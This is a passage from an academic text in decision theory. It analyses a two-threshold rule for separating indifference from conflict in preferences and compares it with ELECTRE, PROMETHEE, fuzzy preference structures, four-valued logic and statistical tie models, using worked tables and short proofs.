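The result also gives τ_κ a more concrete meaning. Setting the threshold to 0.25 amounts to assuming that the ratio between any two of the student's weights could be off by a factor of up to 5/3 in either direction. She has a strict preference when this uncertainty can't change the winner. Conflict then looks much like vagueness about how to weigh things, which is how some philosophers explain hard choices between careers. But the equivalence is only mathematical. The rule would describe her just as well if she were sure that pay and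 interest matter equally to her and still felt torn.

The set of reweightings lets each weight vary independently and to the same extent. But someone might be certain that family time matters half as much as interest, while having little idea how either compares with pay. No value of τ_κ produces the set of weightings we would need for her.

A shorter proof of transitivity gives a stronger result. Suppose the relative balance of x over y and that of y over z are both at least t, where t is not negative. Then κ(x, z), which is the sum of κ(x, y) and κ(y, z), is at least t × (r(x, y) + r(y, z)). By the triangle inequality, this is at least t × r(x, z), so the relative balance of x over z is also at least t. The comparison between the two ends of a chain is therefore at least as one-sided as the least one-sided comparison along the chain.

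The comparison between the first and last options in a chain can be less one-sided than the most one-sided comparison within it. Suppose a raise adds 0.02 to the support for the law job. The job with the raise has a relative balance of 1 over the same job without it, because there is no reason to prefer less money. Without the raise, law has a relative balance of 0.03 over philosophy. With the raise, the support is 0.34 for law and 0.30 for philosophy, which is a relative balance of only 0.06, so the two are still nearly tied.

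He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a close parallel in statistical models of choice, where the chance of choosing x over y depends on the difference in their utilities and on a distance between them. They prove that these models are equivalent to *moderate transitivity*. Roughly, if people usually choose x over y and y over z, they choose x over z at least as reliably as the less reliable of those two choices. *Strong transitivity* would require them to choose x over z at least as reliably as the more reliable of the two. He and Natenzon describe a robust class of findings in which strong transitivity fails and moderate transitivity holds, and they show that moderately transitive models predict new data better than models that satisfy only weak transitivity. Since κ is a difference in utility and r is a distance, a person whose reliability rose with κ divided by r would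 fit their model. Flanigan and Si's own noise model depends instead on κ − τ_κ × r.

### Unanimity models of incomplete preference

In several economic theories, a preference is agreement among different ways of evaluating the options. Aumann's 1962 theory still uses a single utility, which gives a strictly preferred option a higher number, though a higher number doesn't always mean a strict preference. The student's weighted sum of utilities, in which the difference between two options is κ, is such a utility when both thresholds are positive. For example, law scores 0.02 higher than philosophy, but she doesn't prefer it.

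We can't tell from one such utility which pairs a person leaves unranked, so later theories use a set. In Truman Bewley's 1986 model of choice under uncertainty, a person has a set of probabilities where the standard theory has one. She ranks one gamble above another only if it has the higher expected utility under all of them. The earlier bet wins a euro on heads and loses one on tails. If her probabilities of heads range from 0.3 to 0.7, the bet's average return ranges from a loss of 40 cents to a gain of 40 cents, so she ranks it neither above nor below keeping her money.

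Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, do the same with utilities. They consider lotteries and assume that preferences over them satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility except completeness. They show that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, such preferences have a *multi-utility representation*, which is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every function in the set. This set is unique in a well-defined sense.

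The balance test is a unanimity model with one utility for each reweighting. Unanimity models are well understood, so one can defend the test's gaps without inventing a new logic of preference.

The total-support threshold violates *independence*, one of the standard axioms, although the balance test satisfies it. Independence implies that the ranking of two options shouldn't change if we replace each with a lottery that gives a half chance of that option and a half chance of some third prize, the same in both lotteries. If a lottery's value on each consideration is the average of its prizes' values, this halves every gap. The ratio of s+ to s− stays the same, so the balance test gives the same result. But total support, r, also halves, so a strict preference with r = 0.40 becomes indifference at r = 0.20 when τ_r is 0.25.

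### The ranking behind hard choices

When a person who is torn has to choose, she fills the gap in her ranking somehow. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, model this with two relations. The *core* relation contains the rankings she finds easy or obvious, and it is transitive but may be incomplete. The *revealed* relation records what she chooses from each pair, so it is complete but may contain cycles. They impose two conditions to keep the relations consistent:

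- The revealed relation must agree with the core wherever the core ranks a pair. If she is sure that x is strictly better than y, she never chooses y over x.
- If she chooses x over y and is sure that y is at least as good as z, or is sure about x and y and chooses y over z, then she must choose x over z.

The balance test and the ranking by κ together meet these conditions. If x passes the balance test against y, the ranking by κ can't place y above x. If x passes against y but y doesn't pass against x, κ is positive, provided τ_κ is positive. The ranking by κ is therefore a complete and transitive extension of the balance test, and Nishimura and Ok list any such pair of relations among their examples.

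Their main reason for introducing a second relation is that hard choices are often inconsistent with one another. Someone might choose x over y with great difficulty, then y over z, then z over x. But if she resolves every conflict by κ, her forced choices will be transitive, and she will pick the option with the highest weighted sum from any menu. An observer who found no inconsistency in her choices might conclude that she has a complete ranking, even though she was torn over half of them.

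Another way to fill the gaps, used in one of Nishimura and Ok's examples, is to treat every unranked pair as level, so that a person might choose either option. The student would then sometimes choose law and sometimes philosophy, even after a small raise for law, but she would always choose law with the raise over law without it. Her revealed indifference would be intransitive, like the coffee drinker's, so we couldn't tell the two apart from their choices alone, even though hers comes from conflict and the coffee drinker's from steps too small to taste.

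In another of Nishimura and Ok's examples, *completion by advice*, a person takes her hard choices to a consultant who has a complete ranking. This resembles the hospital that uses software to decide clear cases and refers the rest to a committee. Nishimura and Ok prove that the combination satisfies both of their conditions, provided that the consultant agrees with all the easy rankings. The hospital would need similar agreement, because if the committee would have reversed some of the software's clear decisions, the combined policy could go wrong even when the committee is consistent on its own.

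### Where total support breaks a chain

Strict preference under the full rule requires x to pass the balance test and total support to reach τ_r. Distances don't add up along a chain, so the total-support threshold can break it. Take two considerations with equal weight, and set τ_r to 0.40 and τ_κ to 0.15. The options have these utilities:

- x: 0.6 on the first consideration and 0.2 on the second
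- y: 0 on the first and 0.6 on the second
- z: 0.4 on the first and 0 on the second

| Comparison | s+ | s− | r | κ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x with y | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Strict preference for x |
| y with z | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Strict preference for y |
| x with z | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Indifference |

She prefers x to y and y to z, but is indifferent between x and z, even though x is better than z on both considerations. This is because y is far from both of the others, while x and z are close together. Both x and z are worse than y on the second consideration, and most of their differences from y disappear when we compare x and z directly.

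The failure also occurs with both thresholds back at 0.25, for x = (0.4, 0.2), y = (0, 0.4) and z = (0.2, 0), so it doesn't depend on unusual thresholds.

However, such a chain can fail in only one way. Since x passes the balance test against y, and y passes it against z, x also passes it against z. This rules out both conflict and a preference for z, so she must either strictly prefer x to z or be indifferent between them.

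For the same reason, strict preferences never form a cycle when both thresholds are positive. If she strictly prefers x to y, then κ is at least τ_κ × r, and r is at least τ_r, so κ is at least τ_κ × τ_r. Each step of a cycle would have a balance of at least this amount, but the balances around a cycle sum to zero because it ends where it began. If either threshold is zero, the argument fails, and the contradictory preferences on the boundary can return.

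It also follows that a chain can have at most 16 strict preferences when both thresholds are 0.25, however many options there are. Each option in the chain is ahead of the next by at least 0.0625, and no option can be ahead of another by more than 1.

In the standard terminology, which Nishimura and Ok use, a relation is *quasitransitive* if its strict part is transitive, and *acyclic* if its strict part has no cycles, a weaker requirement. The two-threshold rule is always acyclic when both thresholds are positive, but it isn't always quasitransitive. Acyclicity guarantees that any finite menu contains at least one option that no other option beats.

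Which options are unbeaten can still depend on an option she wouldn't choose. If only x and z are available, neither beats the other, and she could take either. If we add y, then x beats y and y beats z, so only x is unbeaten. This violates the Aizerman axiom, by which removing an option she wouldn't choose, here y, should never make a rejected option, here z, acceptable. Choices from a preference structure do satisfy this consistency condition.

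A trader could also exploit her with a *money pump*. She owns x and is willing to swap it for z, since she is indifferent between them. She then pays a little to exchange z for y, and a little more to exchange y for x. She ends up with x again, less two fees. A similar pump works on the coffee drinker, who accepts a series of imperceptibly sweeter cups and then pays to get the first one back, so the problem is not specific to the two-threshold rule. Someone who sees where the trades are leading can refuse the first swap, which suggests that the pump shows the risk of trading carelessly when indifferent more than it proves irrationality.

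A high enough balance threshold removes the problem. Suppose she strictly prefers x to y and y to z, and τ_κ is at least 1/2. Then:

1. κ(x, z) is the sum of two balances, each of which is at least τ_κ × τ_r.
2. Since τ_κ is at least 1/2, that sum is at least τ_r.
3. Total support is never smaller than the balance, so r(x, z) is at least τ_r.
4. Since x also passes the balance test against z, she strictly prefers x to z.

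This threshold requires the winning option to have three times as much support as the other. In general, no lower value will do. If the two steps are mirror images, as in the example, and each only just meets both thresholds, then r(x, z) is 2 × τ_κ × τ_r. This is less than τ_r whenever τ_κ is below 1/2. (If τ_r is very large, the steps might not fit within the utility scales.)

Longer chains restore strict preference because the balance keeps adding up. By the same proof, a chain of n strict preferences guarantees a strict preference between its ends whenever n is at least 1/τ_κ. With τ_κ at 0.25, four steps are always enough.

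The repaired rule, which requires the larger of the two scores to reach a cutoff, is a little better in this respect. It is transitive when λ is at least 2, which corresponds to a τ_κ of 1/3. Each strict preference is then worth at least half the cutoff, so two in a row bring the support for x over z up to the cutoff. We could also stipulate that x is strictly preferred whenever it is better in some respect and worse in none. That would fix the example, but it wouldn't help if z were very slightly better than x on some third consideration. It would also imply that the coffee drinker prefers each cup to the next, which is hard to believe if she can't taste the difference.

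### Sweetening under the rule

Contrary to the small-improvement argument, two equal options can remain unranked under the two-threshold rule after one of them is slightly improved. If two options are identical, s+ and s− are both zero. Improving one of them, x, by an amount e on the weighted scale raises total support to e, all of it for x. She prefers x only when e reaches τ_r, so a smaller improvement does not break the tie.

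Suppose a conflict has support of s on each side, and the improvement adds e to x's existing advantages. For x to win, s + e must be at least λ × s, so e must be at least (λ − 1) × s. With τ_κ at 0.25, this is two thirds of s. The required improvement grows with the stakes, so a raise large enough to decide between two summer jobs can be too small to decide between two careers.

The kind of improvement also matters. One that offsets a disadvantage of x reduces s− and only has to be worth (1 − 1/λ) × s. For s = 0.30, an extra advantage must be worth 0.20 to settle the conflict, while removing a drawback only has to be worth 0.12. So if long hours are what puts the student off law, the rule predicts that better hours would settle her choice in favour of law more easily than an equally valuable raise.

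Some pairs fall between an exact tie and a strong conflict, with a little support on each side. For these pairs, the improvement must both raise total support to τ_r and give x a large enough share of it. The table shows the smallest extra advantage that produces a preference for x when both thresholds are 0.25.

| Support on each side | State before | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Indifference | 0.25 |
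| 0.05 | Indifference | 0.15 |
| 0.09 | Indifference | 0.07 |
| 0.15 | Conflict | 0.10 |
| 0.225 | Conflict | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | Conflict | 0.20 |

The improvement needed first falls and then rises. An improvement of 0.10 would settle a mild conflict but leave two identical options unranked, which is the reverse of what philosophers use the test to show. An improvement of 0.15 is exactly enough to rank one indifferent pair and one conflicted pair. We therefore can't tell from resistance to sweetening whether a person is indifferent or conflicted.

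All three of Chang's premises, read as claims about the student's preferences, can still hold under the rule. She must prefer law with the raise to law without it, but not rank either version against philosophy. Suppose law has support of 0.30 and philosophy 0.40, and the raise adds 0.25 to the support for law. The raise is just large enough for her to prefer law with it, and she remains in conflict between law with the raise, at 0.55, and philosophy, at 0.40.

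But a raise worth 0.25 is a quarter of all the support that any option could have. Chang's $1,000 raise is worth far less, so the rule with this τ_r would make the student indifferent to it, even though people prefer more money to less. To fit people's judgments about small raises, the rule needs a very small τ_r. With τ_r at 0.01 and support of 0.30 on each side, any raise worth at least 0.01 and less than 0.20 satisfies all three premises. The drawback, much as with a τ_r of zero, is that trivial reasons worth only 0.005 on each side are enough to put someone in conflict about the bag and the sandwich.

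### Raising and lowering the stakes

Multiplying every gap by the same factor does separate ties from conflicts, if we look at how the necessary improvement changes. Take the two pairs that both need an improvement of 0.15, and make all the gaps half as large again:

- For the indifferent pair, support on each side rises from 0.05 to 0.075, and the necessary improvement falls from 0.15 to 0.10.
- For the conflicted pair, support rises from 0.225 to 0.3375, and the necessary improvement rises from 0.15 to 0.225.
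- For two identical options there are no gaps to enlarge, so the necessary improvement stays at 0.25.

Scaling up the differences between two options, without sweetening either one, can also distinguish indifference from conflict in some cases. A conflict remains a conflict however much the differences grow. Indifference between options that differ at all eventually gives way to a strict preference if the small reasons were one-sided enough, and to a conflict if they weren't. So if someone who had no preference between two options acquires one when every difference between them grows in proportion, the rule implies that she was previously indifferent rather than torn.

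It may be hard to enlarge every gap equally. Doubling a salary difference needn't double the difference in utility, and there is no obvious way to double how interesting philosophy is. It is easier to lower the stakes by telling people that their choice will take effect only with some probability. If a gamble's value on each consideration is the average value of its outcomes, a one-in-ten chance of the choice taking effect shrinks every gap to a tenth of its size.

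The same device gives an implausible result in the trolley case, though. Total support can't exceed 1 here, so when τ_r is 0.25, any choice with less than a one-in-four chance of taking effect produces indifference. If someone were told that her instructions had a one-in-five chance of taking effect and that the trolley would otherwise stop safely, the rule implies that she would not care whether it was aimed at her mother or at 1,000 strangers. We could avoid this by using a much smaller τ_r, or by measuring total support as if the choice were certain to take effect. Under the second approach, a low probability could no longer turn a conflict into indifference, so experimenters would have to change the options themselves to lower the stakes.

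## Other rules that separate ties from conflicts

Decision analysts had rules that distinguished indifference from incomparability long before Flanigan and Si proposed theirs. They developed most of these rules to help people choose among sites, projects or candidates scored on several criteria. The three pairs with a balance of 0.10 are convenient for testing them. The two-threshold rule gives indifference for scores of 0.15 and 0.05, strict preference for 0.22 and 0.12, and conflict for 0.45 and 0.35.

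### Agreement and veto in ELECTRE

Figueira, Mousseau and Roy (2016), in *ELECTRE Methods*, trace one family of rules to ELECTRE I, which Bernard Roy and his colleagues at the consultancy SEMA proposed in the mid-1960s. These methods ask whether one option *outranks* another. Roughly, x outranks y if there are enough arguments for calling x at least as good as y and no essential reason to reject the claim. A simple version has two tests:

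- Agreement: the considerations on which x is at least as good as y must have enough weight between them.
- Veto: no single consideration may put y too far ahead.

The analyst applies both tests in each direction. If each option outranks the other, they are indifferent. If only one outranks the other, that one is strictly preferred. If neither does, they are incomparable.

In the student's original choice, law is ahead by 0.8 on pay (weight 0.4), while philosophy is ahead by 0.7 on interest (weight 0.4) and by 0.1 on family time (weight 0.2). Suppose agreement requires 60% of the weight and a gap of 0.75 is enough for a veto.

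| Claim | Weight that agrees | Largest gap against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law is at least as good as philosophy | 0.4 | 0.7 (interest) | Fails: too little agreement |
| Philosophy is at least as good as law | 0.6 | 0.8 (pay) | Fails: veto |

Neither career outranks the other, so they are incomparable. The agreement test counts weights and ignores the sizes of the gaps, so without the veto philosophy would be strictly preferred even though the balance slightly favours law. Cailloux and Destercke give a minimal example of the same pattern, in which y is one unit better on two criteria and x is two units better on the other.

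To run the three pairs through ELECTRE, we need the considerations behind their scores. Suppose there are two of equal weight, one favouring each option, so that each gap is twice the corresponding score. Let agreement require half the weight and a veto require a gap of 0.4.

| s+ and s− | Gap for x | Gap for y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Indifference |
| 0.22 and 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.24 | Strict preference for x |
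| 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Incomparability |

These verdicts match those of the two-threshold rule. But with only two considerations, ELECTRE amounts to a separate cutoff of 0.2 for each side, so it also has the faults of such cutoffs.

When there are more considerations, the veto can differ much more from a test on total support. Suppose x is ahead by 0.5 on considerations with 99% of the weight, and y is ahead by 1 on a consideration with the remaining 1%. Then x has 98% of the support, but the veto still makes the pair incomparable. A planner may want this if the last consideration is whether a dam floods a village. If it is the colour of the site office, the planner should give it a weaker veto or none.

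Small gaps also cause problems. Under the settings in the first table, the student is indifferent between two law firms that differ only in pay, by 0.7. The lower-paying firm ties on interest and family time, which together have the required 60% of the weight, and the pay gap is just too small for a veto. Under the two-threshold rule with both thresholds at 0.25, the student strictly prefers the higher-paying firm, because total support is 0.28, all on one side. Raising the 60% requirement would fix the first result.

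Considerations on which the options tie can distort the result more under this rule than under the two-threshold rule. Suppose the student also cares about animal welfare, with a weight of 0.4, and the two careers tie on it. The other weights shrink proportionally, and a tie counts as agreement in both directions, so agreement for law rises from 0.4 to 0.64. Law now outranks philosophy, while the veto still stops philosophy from outranking law. The student therefore strictly prefers law because of a concern that doesn't favor either career. Under the two-threshold rule, such a concern could turn a conflict into indifference, but never into a preference.

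ELECTRE can also produce cycles. Cailloux and Destercke consider three options with scores of (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The first beats the second on two of the three criteria, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. If two criteria were enough for strict preference, the preferences would form a cycle. The veto in their example applies at a gap of two units, so it blocks all three preferences and makes the options incomparable. A weaker veto would leave the cycle in place.

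In return, ELECTRE requires less than the two-threshold rule. *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* lists as a characteristic feature of the family that it can take account of positive and negative reasons without requiring commensurable performances. The agreement test never multiplies a gap by a weight, and the veto applies to one consideration at a time. Someone who refuses to measure the loss of the pyramids and the loss of the panda on one scale could therefore still use ELECTRE, but she would have to say how important each consideration is and how large a loss on each would be unacceptable.

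### Positive and negative flows in PROMETHEE

*A Preference Ranking Organisation Method* (Brans and Vincke, 1985) presents an outranking method meant to be easy for decision-makers to understand. For each consideration, the analyst converts the gap between two options into a degree of preference, using one of six function shapes with at most two parameters. If the degree equals the gap, the weighted sum of degrees in favour of x is s+, and that in favour of y is s−.

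PROMETHEE then gives each option two numbers. Its *positive flow* is its average support against each of the other options, and its *negative flow* is the average support of the other options against it. The two versions of the method use the flows differently:

- PROMETHEE I ranks x above y if x has at least as high a positive flow and at least as low a negative flow, and is strictly better on one of them. If both flows are equal, the options are indifferent. If x is higher on both flows or lower on both, they are incomparable.
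- PROMETHEE II subtracts the negative flow from the positive flow and ranks the options by the result. It therefore ranks everything, with ties allowed, and has no incomparability.

With only two options, PROMETHEE I produces no incomparability either. The positive flow of x is s+, which is also the negative flow of y, so the option with the higher positive flow always has the lower negative flow. Both versions rank x above y in all three test pairs, however strong the opposing reasons are.

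Incomparability appears only when there are options besides x and y. Suppose we add an exact copy of y to the menu. The flows of x stay the same, but those of y are halved, because nothing separates y from its copy.

| s+ and s− | Flows of x (positive, negative) | Flows of y (positive, negative) | PROMETHEE I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.025, 0.075 | Prefers x |
| 0.22 and 0.12 | 0.22, 0.12 | 0.06, 0.11 | Incomparable |
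| 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.175, 0.225 | Incomparable |

With the copy present, x wins only if it has at least twice y's support, so PROMETHEE I behaves like the two-threshold rule with a balance threshold of one third and no threshold on total support. If we replace the copy with an option halfway between x and y on every consideration, x wins all three comparisons again.

We can find the limits of this effect from the definitions, for a menu of n options:

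1. An option's flows add up to its average total support against the rest of the menu, and they differ by its net flow.
2. It follows that x and y are incomparable exactly when their average total supports differ by more than their net flows do.
3. The net flows of x and y differ by n/(n − 1) times the balance between them.
4. Total support is a distance, so the averages can differ by at most (n − 2)/(n − 1) times the total support between x and y.

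The pair can therefore be incomparable only if its relative balance is below (n − 2)/n, which is zero for two options, one third for three and one half for four. Below that limit, the result depends on whether one option is more unusual than the other relative to the rest of the menu. That may be useful when ranking a fixed list of projects, but it isn't a good account of a person being torn, because the student's difficulty in choosing between law and philosophy shouldn't depend on whether a second university has offered her the same philosophy job.

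By the third step, PROMETHEE II ranks options exactly as the balance does when degrees equal gaps. It also ranks either your mother or the 1,000 strangers above the other, based on whatever small difference remains after subtraction.

### Degrees of preference in fuzzy structures

So far, the answer to "is x at least as good as y?" has been yes or no. Bouyssou and Vincke (2007), in *Binary relations and preference modelling*, mention other answers that a model might allow, including "I do not know" and a degree of credibility between 0 and 1, which is the kind of answer fuzzy preference structures use.

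Let a be the degree to which x is at least as good as y, and b the degree to which y is at least as good as x. With yes-or-no answers, strict preference for x means "a and not b", indifference means "a and b", and incomparability means "neither a nor b". With degrees, "not a" becomes 1 − a, but "and" can be defined in several ways. The most common are the smaller of the two degrees, their product, and Łukasiewicz's version, which adds the degrees, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero.

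Öztürk and colleagues report a theorem that the obvious approach, choosing one version of "and" and its matching "or", can't work. Combining strict preference for x with indifference should give "x is at least as good as y", but it doesn't. For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the product gives 0.3 for both strict preference and indifference. The matching "or" combines these into 0.51 instead of 0.6.

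János Fodor and Marc Roubens avoided the problem by stating axioms for the three relations directly, which lets one use different versions of "and" for different relations and ordinary addition for "or". Three solutions are standard:

| Version of "and" for preference | Strict preference for x | Indifference | Incomparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller degree | min(a, 1 − b) | max(a + b − 1, 0) | max(1 − a − b, 0) |
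| Product | a × (1 − b) | a × b | (1 − a) × (1 − b) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a − b, 0) | min(a, b) | min(1 − a, 1 − b) |

In each row, the degrees of strict preference for x and indifference add up to a. Strict preference for y has the same formula as strict preference for x, with a and b exchanged. If we include it, the four degrees add up to 1.

Bernard De Baets and Bart Van de Walle, with Etienne Kerre, started from preference, indifference and incomparability themselves, and required that they cover every pair without overlapping. If "and" is multiplication, two relations don't overlap only when one of them has degree zero, so every pair must belong entirely to one relation. Łukasiewicz's "and" allows partial degrees, because 0.4 and 0.6 combine to zero.

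To apply the formulas to the three pairs, we have to decide what a and b are. It is tempting to use s+ for a and s− for b. But when hardly anything speaks for either option, both would be close to zero, and the bag and the sandwich would come out incomparable. It works better to treat support for y as an objection to the claim that x is at least as good, so that a is 1 − s− and b is 1 − s+. The Łukasiewicz row then gives:

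| s+ and s− | Strict preference for x | Indifference | Incomparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.22 and 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

In these formulas, strict preference is the balance of support, incomparability is the smaller of the two scores (half of Kaplan's index of ambivalence), and indifference is whatever remains. Incomparability grows as the opposing reasons get stronger, which is how we would want the pairs to differ.

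However, the result depends heavily on which row we use. With the same inputs, the "smaller degree" row gives strict preferences of s+ for x and s− for y, indifference of 1 − r, and no incomparability as long as total support is at most 1. We could not determine which row to use from any information about the student.

It is also unclear what a degree of 0.35 means. Öztürk and colleagues note that such a value may represent the intensity of a preference, its credibility, or the proportion of people who hold it. If we give each pair the verdict with the largest degree, all three pairs count as indifferent. We would have to add cutoffs to get the verdicts of the two-threshold rule, so the fuzzy approach mostly postpones choosing the thresholds.

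### Missing and contradictory reasons

The answer "I do not know" can have opposite causes, as the example of Anaxagoras the philosopher and Anaxagoras the dog showed. In *Double threshold orders*, Tsoukiàs and Vincke separate these causes by assessing the reasons for a claim independently of the reasons against it. The claim "x is at least as good as y" is true if there are sufficient reasons only for it, false if there are sufficient reasons only against it, contradictory if there are both, and unknown if there are neither.

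The reverse claim also has one of these four values, which gives ten relations if we count x over y and y over x as the same relation. Strict preference means that one claim is true and the other false. When both claims have the same value, there are four possibilities:

| Both claims are | Name of the relation |
|---|---|
| True | Strict indifference |
| False | Incomparability |
| Contradictory | Weak indifference |
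| Unknown | Weak incomparability |

Tsoukiàs and Vincke regard their approach as a generalisation of ELECTRE's two tests, so we can treat agreement as the reason for a claim and a veto as the reason against it. With the settings used for the three pairs, agreement holds in both directions for each pair, and only the vetoes differ. The pair with scores of 0.15 and 0.05 has no vetoes, so both claims are true and the options are strictly indifferent. For 0.22 and 0.12, the claim that x is at least as good is true and the reverse claim is contradictory, which represents hesitation between indifference and preference for x. For 0.45 and 0.35, both claims are contradictory.

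The logic thus separates all three pairs, but it calls the last one, which ELECTRE calls incomparable, "weakly indifferent". Tsoukiàs and Vincke explain that the options could be indifferent, but that there is strong evidence against this in both directions. They keep "incomparability" for pairs in which neither claim has enough in its favour and there is a serious objection to each. A person who is torn between two options could be in either state.

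The main advantage of the four-valued logic is that it can represent missing information. Suppose the student has no idea what hours either career involves. The two-threshold rule needs a value for the gap in family time, and if the analyst enters zero, the student looks like someone who knows that the hours are the same. In the four-valued logic, the analyst can record that there are no reasons either way.

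Even so, a claim can be "unknown" when no information is missing. In the student's original choice, she knows everything relevant about both careers, but the claim that law is at least as good is "unknown" because it has too little agreement and no veto against it. The claim that philosophy is at least as good has enough agreement but also a veto against it, so it is contradictory. Tsoukiàs and Vincke call this combination of values "maximal hesitation". The truth value alone doesn't distinguish ignorance from weak reasons, so one also has to record why the evidence falls short.

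The title *Double threshold orders* could also mislead a reader who knows Flanigan and Si's rule. In a double threshold order, both thresholds apply to the same quantity, the difference between the two options' numbers. A small difference means indifference, a large one means strict preference, and anything in between means hesitation. If the numbers are weighted sums of utility, the difference is 0.10 for all three pairs, so thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15 would class them all as hesitation. This is hesitation between calling the options equal and calling one slightly better, so it can't represent the strong opposing reasons of someone who is torn.

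### Comparing only the strongest arguments

People often can't say how much one reason outweighs another, but they can say that some reasons matter a great deal and others only a little. In *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier and Jean-François Bonnefon study rules that need only these rough judgments. Each option has a list of pros and cons, each with a level of importance, and no number of weak arguments can outweigh a strong one.

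In their example, Luc is choosing between two holidays. The first has one strong pro (beautiful scenery) and two strong cons (the high price and an airline that people distrust). The second has three weak pros (a tennis court, a swimming pool and a disco) and one strong con (it is in a non-democratic region).

One rule, BiLexi, starts at the highest level of importance and counts pros and cons separately. It moves to a lower level only if the counts are equal.

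| Strong arguments | First holiday | Second holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Pros | 1 | 0 |
| Cons | 2 | 1 |

The first holiday wins on pros and the second wins on cons, so they are incomparable, and the tennis court doesn't affect the result. A more decisive rule, Lexi, lets a strong pro cancel a strong con of the same holiday. This leaves each holiday with one strong con, so Luc moves on to the weak arguments and picks the second holiday. The implicative rule compares only the most important argument on each side. Under this rule he picks the first holiday, since both have strong cons but only the first has a strong pro. A cruder rule, BiPoss, treats every argument against one holiday as an argument for the other. Both holidays then have strong arguments for them, so Luc is indifferent.

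Four reasonable-looking rules therefore give four different answers for the same man. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon admit that indifference in BiPoss includes cases where one would expect incomparability. They add that the difference matters in practice, because picking at random makes sense when both options are equally attractive, but not when any choice leaves a reason for regret.

These rules can't use the scores of the three pairs directly, because 0.45 and 0.35 might belong to the same level of importance or to different ones. Suppose both count as strong. There is still a question about which option the arguments belong to:

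- If high pay is a strong pro of law and interesting work is a strong pro of philosophy, each career has one strong pro. BiLexi and the implicative rule both give indifference.
- If high pay is a strong pro of law and dull work is a strong con of law, while philosophy has no strong arguments either way, both rules give incomparability.

The support scores are the same in both descriptions, since dull work in law counts as support for philosophy. BiLexi and the implicative rule respond to conflict within an option. They suit choices like one of the paper's examples, whether to go on a dangerous trip to an extraordinary forest or stay at home. But a person can be just as torn between two attractive options with no drawbacks, and these rules treat this as a tie.

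### Statistical models of ties

The remaining rules start from data. In the standard statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, each option has a positive strength, v for x and w for y, and a person picks x with probability v/(v + w). The logarithm of v/w is proportional to the difference between the options' scores. When the scores are weighted sums of utility, this difference is the balance κ.

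P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper (1967) and Roger Davidson (1970) extended the model to let people report a tie. Rao and Kupper add a constant θ, which is at least 1:

- Probability of x = v / (v + θw)
- Probability of y = w / (w + θv)
- Probability of a tie = (θ² − 1) × vw / ((v + θw) × (w + θv))

One way to understand this is that the person perceives the difference between the scores with some random error, and reports a tie whenever the perceived difference is too small. The logarithm of θ sets how small. Davidson instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the strengths, with a constant ν that is at least zero:

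- Probability of x = v / (v + w + ν√(vw))
- Probability of a tie = ν√(vw) / (v + w + ν√(vw))

In both models, multiplying v and w by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probability of a tie depends only on v/w, and therefore only on κ. At the noise level used before, people pick x about 55% of the time when the balance is 0.02. At that noise level, with θ = 2 and ν = 1, each of the three pairs with a balance of 0.10 has a 27% probability of a tie in Rao and Kupper's model and a 31% probability in Davidson's.

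The problem is clearest for balanced pairs. The last column of this table gives the probabilities in Flanigan and Si's response model, in which people report a noisy version of their state. Both thresholds are again 0.25.

| s+ and s− | Tie, Rao and Kupper | Tie, Davidson | Flanigan and Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 33% | 33% | Indifference, 100% |
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 33% | 33% | Conflict, 36% |
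| 0.45 and 0.45 | 33% | 33% | Conflict, 81% |

Either tie model predicts the same rate of ties for the bag and the sandwich as for your mother and the strangers if the two pairs have equal balances of support. Fitting the model to more data wouldn't change this, because no value of θ or ν makes the two rates differ.

The models are more alike than they look in the table. With the usual logistic noise, Flanigan and Si's probabilities above the total-support threshold are the same as Rao and Kupper's, except that the logarithm of θ is proportional to τ_κ × r instead of constant, so it grows with total support. One could therefore see the two-threshold rule as a tie model in which people need a larger lead when more is at stake, with a separate response for pairs where little is at stake. A statistician who prefers the older model could get much of the benefit by letting θ depend on r, if she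 can estimate r.

### The rules side by side

In the table below, a conflict zone "widens with the stakes" if x needs a larger balance to win when all the gaps grow in proportion. Missing information means the person or the analyst doesn't know how the options compare in some respect, which is not the same as knowing that they hardly differ.

| Rule | Numbers it keeps | Separates conflict from missing information? | Does the conflict zone widen with the stakes? |
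|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | Two per pair: s+ and s− | No | Yes, in proportion |
| ELECTRE | Two per direction: weight that agrees, largest gap against | No | Yes, once opposing gaps are large enough for a veto |
| PROMETHEE I | Two per option: positive and negative flow | No | Yes, but only if the menu has other options |
| PROMETHEE II | One per option: net flow | No | It has no conflict zone |
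| Fuzzy structures | Two per pair: a and b | No | The degree of incomparability rises, under some formulas |
| Four-valued logic | Two yes-or-no answers per direction: reasons for, reasons against | Yes, if the analyst records why reasons are lacking | Depends on the tests that supply the reasons |
| BiLexi | Two counts per option at each level of importance | No | No, unless arguments move to another level |
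| Rao and Kupper, Davidson | One per option, plus one constant for ties | No | No: there is a single tie response, and it depends only on κ |

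## Telling indifference from conflict in behaviour

Behaviour could help us choose between these rules if it showed when people are indifferent and when they are torn. A single forced choice doesn't show this. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that an observer can infer a preference directly from a choice only if preferences are complete. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, goes further and argues that an observer can't tell indifference from incompleteness by looking at one-shot choices.

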